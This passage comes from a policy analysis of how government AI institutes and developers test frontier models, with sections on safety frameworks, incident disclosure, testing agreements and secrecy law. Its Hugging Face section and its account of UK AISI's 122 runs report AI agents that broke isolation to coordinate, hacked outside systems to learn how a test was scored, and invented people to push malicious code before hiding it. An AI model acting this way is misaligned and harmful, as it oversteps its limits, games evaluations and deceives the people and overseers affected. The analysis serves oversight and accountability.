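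OpenAI's framework did not require it to wait for UK AISI or to follow the institute's findings, and the other two companies' policies also leave the decision to the company. The table combines provisions from different years because the policies have changed and Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 was made under an older version.

| Developer | Part played by governments or other outsiders | Who decides |
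|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Third parties test capabilities if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and testing is feasible; the clause does not mention governments | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Anthropic | In 2025, notice to a US government body when a model needed more than the basic protections; in 2026, outside experts review some Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
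| Google DeepMind | In the February 2025 version, an aim to inform government authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | An internal governance body |

Under the Anthropic and Google DeepMind provisions, the company gives information to the government after making its own assessment. OpenAI's rules leave more room for a government to influence the company's decision, because its leaders base that decision on "the totality of available evidence", which can include a government's results. However, OpenAI could receive an alarming result from an institute, give it little weight and still follow its framework.

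A threshold decision may depend little on a definite measurement, as Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 shows. In May 2025 the company activated its stronger protections for the model because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra in August 2026. CAISI and UK AISI attacked the classifiers that formed part of Anthropic's protections, which could show whether the protections held but not whether Opus 4 needed them.

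Anthropic was more definite about the next level up, concluding that Opus 4 had not reached it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic similarly reported that the model had reached one chemical and biological threshold but not the higher one. OpenAI also placed Astra at High in biology and chemistry but not Critical.

These negative findings need outside checking more than the positive ones, because a developer avoids extra work and delay by placing a model below a threshold and has little reason to falsely place one above it. However, the known government tests of Astra did not address OpenAI's negative decisions. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation, tested the model's biological abilities, and OpenAI describes no outside test behind its conclusion that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement. When OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna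 later in September, it placed both below Critical in cybersecurity after running its own automated tests. That conclusion is plausible, since GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders have only OpenAI's results to judge it by.

### What agreement between tester and developer confirms

If an institute had tested Astra's hacking or biological abilities and agreed with OpenAI's results, this would have given some support to OpenAI's decision, but would not necessarily have confirmed it. A developer can make a technical mistake, do too little to elicit the model's abilities or leave out an awkward result, and an independent test makes each of these less likely to go unnoticed. If the company and the institute each had a one in five chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors were independent, both would miss it only one time in 25.

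The institute's and the developer's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the developer supplies the checkpoint the institute tests and often explains how to run it. If a fault in that checkpoint hides an ability, both may miss it, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

Even if an institute reproduced OpenAI's results exactly, that wouldn't show that the thresholds are in the right place. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks Astra to predict how well altered versions of a harmless gene-delivery virus will assemble. Astra scored 0.528 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, and OpenAI's preliminary threshold for the Critical level is 0.600. An institute that repeated the test and also got 0.528 would confirm the score, but not that danger begins at 0.600 rather than 0.500. OpenAI introduced three other tests for the Critical level with this release, and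 admits that setting a threshold is difficult for each. It chose the thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on how the developer scores refusals. In a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.3 per cent of the questions correctly, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80 per cent for the High level. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice. An institute could reproduce both figures and still not know whether Astra had reached the threshold until OpenAI said which figure counts.

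An institute could dispute the threshold itself, arguing that 0.600 is too high or that one browser and one operating system are enough to count as "many" critical systems. That would be an opinion about what the framework ought to mean, and OpenAI's leadership would be free under the framework to disagree. A conflicting measurement is harder to dismiss, because the developer has to explain why its own test gave a different answer. UK AISI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol leaves OpenAI with such a difference to explain on alignment, although no threshold in the Preparedness Framework depends on the answer.

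## The Hugging Face breach: what testing before release does not reach

A government institute usually gets to test a model because its developer is about to release it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The main model behind the agents was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. Testing before release would have missed this model even if every developer had given the institutes everything they asked for.

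*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls the breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. The breach is also an unusually well documented case of what happens inside a developer between releases, when several of the framework duties apply.

### Who knew what, and when

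The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the prototype was responsible for most of the activity.

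The timeline below comes mostly from OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission | An OpenAI team, which noticed this and saw an agent using an improvised message board at around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff, who advised that the run did not have to stop |
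| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal software server | The leaders of the incident response, who did not grasp the importance of the message board |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but nobody had identified the attacker |
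| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports | The public, which can now read about the warnings in May and June |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. When the companies compared findings three days later, they learned that Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

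By then, 55 days had passed since agents first got onto the internet in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site in May. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking its agents' use of Hugging Face accounts that month to the July attack. Testing either model might have revealed that it was good at hacking, but not that the people handling the July incident were unaware of something another OpenAI team had seen in May.

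### What CAISI and UK AISI were told

OpenAI's account of its initial response names Hugging Face, the maker of the compromised software, a security company, METR and Redwood, but no government body. OpenAI may have told CAISI or UK AISI privately, since it works with both, but the account gives no date for this. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed it publicly.

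The legal duty that came closest to applying was in California's SB-53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A deputy director of that office told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

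Even a reportable incident would not necessarily have reached CAISI. The developer sends its report to a state office, Cal OES. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, allows state officials to pass reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It also exempts the reports from California's public records law. Developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That duty could cover a prototype that never leaves the company, but the state would receive only the developer's summary of its own assessment.

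In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The chair of the responsible committee still had to ask this six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that any duty to tell UK AISI was obscure, if it existed at all.

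### Private investigators on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI wrote one of the two reports published on 26 August (37 pages). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, wrote the other (91 pages). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI had asked them to write it.

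Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

The investigators had deep access, but only to what the agents did. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so their work does not confirm what OpenAI says about the decision of 27 June or about who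 knew what on 5 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a more troubling footnote, METR admits that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who depends on invitations faces the same pressure. UK AISI's access also depends on good relations with developers.

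Several critics wanted an investigation that OpenAI did not control. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, if necessary by law. *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* (MacKenzie) describes a coalition's request for a government investigation with independent auditors. In a letter published by his office (2026), Rep. Casar complained that OpenAI had answered his questions without releasing the logs he had asked for.

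METR itself has argued for a broader investigation. It wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Six days at OpenAI were enough to describe the agents' behaviour in detail but not to audit the company.

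### How Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed other incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers reported incidents of their own. The Indian Express reported in August that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments and paused the evaluations. Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during testing by Irregular, according to eWEEK.

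OpenAI's wider review took longer to produce results. On 28 July the company reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed login details on other services. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties about a broader range of behaviour, including bypassing access controls and leaving messages on public wiki pages, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. Some of the websites were government-run, and newspapers named the US Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, among the bodies affected.

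The increase does not prove that OpenAI understated the problem in July, because the September review covered more kinds of behaviour and was still going on. OpenAI also warned affected organisations directly, which publishing a total would not have done, but it generally withholds their names. MeriTalk's account does not give the number of runs searched, so readers cannot work out how common the behaviour was, as they can from Anthropic's figure. Both companies searched their own records and decided what counted, and an outsider would need the transcripts to know what they had missed.

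### What a checker would need inside the company

The Hugging Face breach did not necessarily violate OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers only catastrophic harm. Checking whether OpenAI followed the framework that summer would require evidence mostly unrelated to how the models perform in tests.

In July, OpenAI promised to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee for review under the framework, and said it was already briefing the committee on new controls. To verify this, a checker would need the dated briefings and minutes. The incident records from May and June would matter more, because a checker could use them to find out whether either body had heard of the warnings before the attack.

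Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, two days after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. A checker would want to know who approved the restart, what that person knew about the problems, and which rule gave them the authority. If the framework has no rule about restarting an evaluation of an unreleased model, even a poor decision would not breach it.

Control of internal use is harder to check because internal models can run under very different conditions from products. After the incident, OpenAI tested its products' automatic reviewer on some of the agents' runs and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. In a new test, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could also fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A government institute that tested only the finished product might therefore have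 got a reassuring result while the same model was dangerous in OpenAI's research systems. To check internal use, the institute would need a list of the models running inside the company and the permissions and safeguards that applied to each run.

Securing a model's weights requires knowing where all the copies are. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the prototype's family of models had been shut down and the weights locked away. OpenAI then found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. That checkpoint had been getting little traffic and may have been harmless, but others could also be missing from OpenAI's inventory. A checker would need to compare the inventory with storage and access logs, especially for 19 July, when agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

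Decisions to stop are the hardest to judge from outside, because a company can stop for reasons unrelated to its framework. OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. Platformer had already asked OpenAI whether the model had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires a halt, and got no answer (*A big week for AI denialism*). Platformer thought the attack seemed to fit the definition, but this is debatable because the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and Hugging Face is one company. OpenAI later named Astra as its first Critical model, which implies that the prototype never received that rating.

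A checker would need OpenAI's assessment of the prototype against the threshold, if OpenAI made one, to learn whether the company had to stop and whether it should have stopped sooner. Whether the halt was required or voluntary matters because OpenAI can end a voluntary halt when it likes.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI claims privileged access to companies' development methods. If that is right, it knows more about the companies than its published tests suggest, possibly including internal practices that are not public. But the benefit Narayan described to Parliament in March 2026 came from testing models, which had found many vulnerabilities that developers fixed before release. Privileged access would help an institute check a company only if it covered approvals, incident records and decisions that the company might prefer not to discuss.

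The institute can also discover dangerous behaviour that developers' tests missed. In July 2026 it ran 122 cyber evaluations of seven models on simulated networks. The models had internet access and ran without the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the evaluations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

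In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run out of 35, while the Mythos 5 actions came from nine out of 43. These figures are weak evidence for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 does not contradict Anthropic's three cases in 141,000, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and AISI also counted failed attempts.

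AISI's findings are good evidence about what these models may do when they have a hard task, internet access and few safeguards. Developers' own research systems can provide similar conditions, as OpenAI's did, so the findings are relevant to internal use as well as release. AISI also warned of agents that exceed their authority in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". But the 122 runs could not show whether Anthropic or OpenAI had such controls, or whether their managers had acted on earlier warnings.

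The institute's investigation of itself came much closer to compliance checking. An alert on 28 July led staff to a suspicious run, and they ended all the runs within an hour and then reviewed all 122. AISI admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It could reach this conclusion because it had access to the transcripts, the security logs and the people who had made the decision. It has published no comparable account of a developer.

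AISI also plans to have METR review the incident independently. Both the company and the government institute sought an outside opinion from the same private organisation, and both had a say in what it would examine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators within AI developers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would match this.

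Government staff could count as third parties, but the pledges as reported do not guarantee a place for CAISI or UK AISI. The nearest precedent, the investigation at OpenAI in July and August, involved only private researchers. An embedded evaluator could see what a visiting tester cannot, such as a prototype not due for release or an approval given after the work has begun.

The evaluators' usefulness will depend on what the companies let them see and report. METR's and Redwood's researchers worked in OpenAI's offices, but their remit did not cover the company's handling of the incident. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June would have needed access to security alerts to learn that an ExploitGym run was going ahead despite an alert. They would also have needed permission to speak to outsiders before they could warn a government institute.

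## The CAISI agreements: terms, confidentiality and publication

CAISI has agreements with five American developers. Their terms determine what testers can tell outsiders, including whether the public can hear about a dangerous result, and whether other parts of the government can act on it. NIST has announced all five agreements, but none of their text appears to be public.

### Five agreements

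In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these were to give it access to "major new models" before and after their release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. In the announcement, NIST did not say who would decide which models were major or whether results would be published.

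On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of them. CAISI had renegotiated its two older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

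The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. These agencies give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

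The figure of 40, like the British total of 30 models, seems to include tests done after release, and CAISI may have evaluated some models more than once.

CAISI's remit changed between the first agreements and the latest ones. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed it to lead "unclassified evaluations" and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Less than a year later, the agreements provided for classified work too. Classified work lets testers compare a model's answers with what the government secretly knows about weapons, but it also makes publication less likely.

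The list of risks does not mention AI systems that escape human control or automate AI research, although the words "such as" mean it could include both. OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for automated research in their frameworks. If CAISI interprets its remit narrowly, it may never test whether a model has reached them.

Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 11 May that the link to the May announcement led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. The Commerce Department removed the page without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal does not show that the agreements lapsed, but it left the public without the government's own description of them.

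### The terms that matter

An outsider would need to read at least four parts of each agreement to know how far CAISI could serve as a check on the five companies.

| Subject | What the agreement would settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Which material a company can declare confidential, and for how long | Nothing |
| Publication | Whether CAISI needs the company's consent or only has to let it comment | Nothing |
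| Withdrawal | Whether a company can leave during a test, and with how much notice | The agreements are voluntary |
| Use against the company | Whether CAISI can pass findings to agencies with power to act on them | Other agencies can take part in evaluations |

The last of these became a practical question in June 2026. On 12 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a directive to Anthropic. Access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was suspended worldwide within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June.

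CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, though Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. However, the U.S. Department of Commerce lists BIS among the bureaus that CAISI regularly works with. The public does not know whether Anthropic's agreement allows CAISI to share test results with BIS, though Anthropic presumably does.

A clause that bars such use would let the company show CAISI its weaknesses without fearing a ban, so the testers would probably learn more. But if they found that the company had broken its own safety framework, they might be unable to tell anyone with the power to respond.

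The British government has published more. It released memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. All three are non-binding statements of intent that cover much besides security, including the use of AI in public services. They provide for cooperation with UK AISI but are too general to set the terms of a particular test, such as a delivery date, a named checkpoint and rules on publication. If UK AISI has agreements that detailed, they do not appear to be public either.

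In September 2026, UK AISI published the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had left out of its system card. This implies that the institute's terms allow it to publish at least some results that a developer would rather keep private, though nobody has disclosed whether it needed OpenAI's consent.

### What information law protects

In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release a record unless another law prohibits this or disclosure would harm an interest that one of the Act's exemptions protects, according to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026).

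The fourth exemption is the most useful to AI companies. It covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), when it held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement would provide that assurance. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

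Safeguard designs, internal reports and unreleased models are therefore well protected. CAISI's own scores are less clearly protected. CAISI produces them, so they are not obviously information "obtained from" a company, although a score can reveal something confidential about an unreleased model. The government could also rely on other exemptions, such as those for classified material and internal deliberations.

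UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Under section 43, the government can withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong. Section 41 protects information that someone else gave the government in confidence. It has no separate public interest test, but a court would weigh the public interest when deciding whether disclosure was a breach of confidence.

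Section 41 may not cover the agreements themselves. In 2006 the Information Tribunal held that Derry City Council's concluded contract with Ryanair was not information the council had obtained from the airline, because the two sides had made it together. By the same reasoning, a request for UK AISI's testing terms could succeed where a request for a developer's documents would fail, though the government might still cite commercial harm or national security.

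Agencies can be slow to handle such requests. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for reviewing models before release. In August, Protect Democracy asked four American agencies for the framework, which had not been published. Protect Democracy (2026) reported in a court filing that BIS and the Treasury had not acknowledged the requests. The White House science office replied that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked Protect Democracy to paste the text into an email.

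Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, a few days before the normal limit of 20 working days ran out, because it had asked for faster treatment. It argues in its complaint that information about model reviews becomes outdated within weeks, as each new release is reviewed. The same would be true of records about CAISI's tests. But Protect Democracy did not ask for CAISI's agreements or send its requests to NIST, so the agencies' silence is not evidence that NIST would refuse to release the agreements.

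### Public reports on Chinese models

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models than about American ones. The table shows how the public learned the results of some of the two institutes' better-documented tests.

| Models | Tester | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Both institutes | The institutes' joint reports |
| ChatGPT agent and Claude's classifiers, 2025 | Both institutes | Mainly the companies' own posts |
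| DeepSeek models, September 2025 | CAISI | CAISI's report |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CAISI | CAISI's report |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | UK AISI | The developers' system cards |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Both institutes | The institutes' joint assessment |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | OpenAI's system card; later UK AISI's account of one test |

The 2024 reports seem to be the last in which the American institute itself published full results on an American model. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) leaves the details of the 2025 safeguard tests to the companies' own posts. If the total of more than 40 evaluations includes the two 2024 reports, CAISI has published full results for fewer than one in 20.

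CAISI gives far more detail about Chinese models. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes how CAISI ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro against other models. The agency combined nine public benchmarks in fields such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity with PortBench, an internal test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. It has also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even so, NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates language models.

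In July 2026 the two institutes reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had attempted offensive cyber operations despite its safeguards. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted this finding in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Khanna 2026). He also complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study both and publish the results as appropriate.

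One reason for the imbalance is that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models' weights. CAISI can test these models without an agreement, so it owes their developers no confidentiality and cannot lose access by publishing. American officials also have a political interest in publicising the faults of Chinese rivals.

The government has published more evidence about developers that give CAISI no special access than about the five that do. Confidentiality does not fully explain this difference, because CAISI could publish tests of American models already on sale without revealing anything a company gave it privately. It already uses such models for comparison in its reports on Chinese ones.

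In June 2026 the White House restricted publication further. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's June executive order, which set up a classified process for judging models' hacking abilities. The pause cannot explain the earlier lack of reports on American models, and it was evidently not total, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July.

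Because CAISI publishes so little, the public depends on developers' system cards for government findings on American models. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. Readers of the cards cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or reported its findings privately.

A developer also chooses which government results to publish and what to present alongside them, as OpenAI did with Astra, and it has a stake in what readers conclude.

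### An institute without a statute

CAISI is in a weak position to insist on publishing more. No law sets out its duties, although members of Congress have drafted bills that would. It receives $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million government loan.

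Its leadership has also changed quickly. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. He was out after four days, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes him as reportedly pushed out. The accounts of his departure differ:

- Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic.
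- The Commerce Department's version, in Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, is that it selected someone else while Burns was still going through the onboarding process.

The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) names NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

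By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was moving closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior officials would move there, answering to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The report also said that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier.

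ABC News carried a similar account in November from two unnamed former officials, who said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Defenders expect the arrangement to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be right, in which case CAISI would have more findings to report but less freedom to report them.

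### The case for secrecy and its limits

The security argument for withholding test results is persuasive when a weakness is newly discovered. Details of how a model could help with biological weapons may remain dangerous for a long time, but most security flaws can safely be published after a delay. OpenAI fixed the two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent and then described them publicly, with no sign that this harmed anyone.

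Companies' candour with testers is harder to assess. They might share less if any finding could end up in the press or as evidence in court, and outsiders could not tell what they had withheld. The record so far is mildly reassuring. The institutes published results on Claude and o1 in 2024, including successful attacks on Claude's safeguards, and both developers gave them deeper access the following year.

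Companies can also withdraw, which gives any institute that relies on voluntary cooperation a reason to be discreet. But they would lose the help of government testers, who find flaws that the companies then fix. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That makes the company less likely to withdraw over an embarrassing report.

None of these arguments answers the objection that a finding nobody may publish cannot serve as a public check. If CAISI warns a developer in confidence that its safeguards are failing, the developer may act on the warning and make the model safer, but customers and legislators cannot tell whether it repaired the safeguards or released the model anyway. Developers make the promises in their safety frameworks to the public, so the public needs some of the evidence to judge whether they kept them.

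Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June 2026 to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and strengthen the American industry (Budd, 2026). He also called the National Security Agency's cybersecurity expertise critical and wanted the agency and CAISI to work together. His letter shows that people can support publication without wanting tighter regulation of AI companies.

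Much of what is missing could be published at little risk. In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy distinguishes classified benchmarks, which it does not seek, from the rules and contracts around them. CAISI's agreements belong mostly to the second category. A clause on who approves a report, for example, would not help anyone attack a model. CAISI could also list the models it has tested, with the version, dates and subjects covered, and state whether the developer disputed the results. For unreleased models, it could wait until release, when the product is no longer secret.

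## Executive Order 14409: a classified test with an unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second American route for testing AI models before release, alongside CAISI's agreements with developers. Security agencies run it, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. The test is classified, and the White House has not published the framework under which developers take part.

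### What the order provides for

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

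- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. They are also a maximum, so a developer could give the government two days and still comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

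Another clause bars reading the order as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can therefore decline testing, or release a model before the testers have finished, without breaching the order. The legal news site Just Security argues that Trump could lawfully have made approval compulsory only by relying on an existing statute, which he did not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a compulsory system would also need a benchmark that shows when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

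The departments of the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence) share the main work. They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST, among others. The NSA's director can also make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording could mean either setting the threshold or deciding which models meet it. In the second case, the same official helps to write the test and then judges models against it.

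### What is left to CAISI

The order does not mention CAISI and gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argued that Trump should have set up a public standard for evaluations instead of strengthening the intelligence agencies.

CAISI keeps its agreements with developers, and the new benchmark covers only hacking, so CAISI is the obvious American body to test models for chemical and biological risks and to test their safeguards. In cybersecurity, its role depends on how much help the NSA wants. The two may work together closely, since NSA experts already belong to the taskforce that supports CAISI's evaluations.

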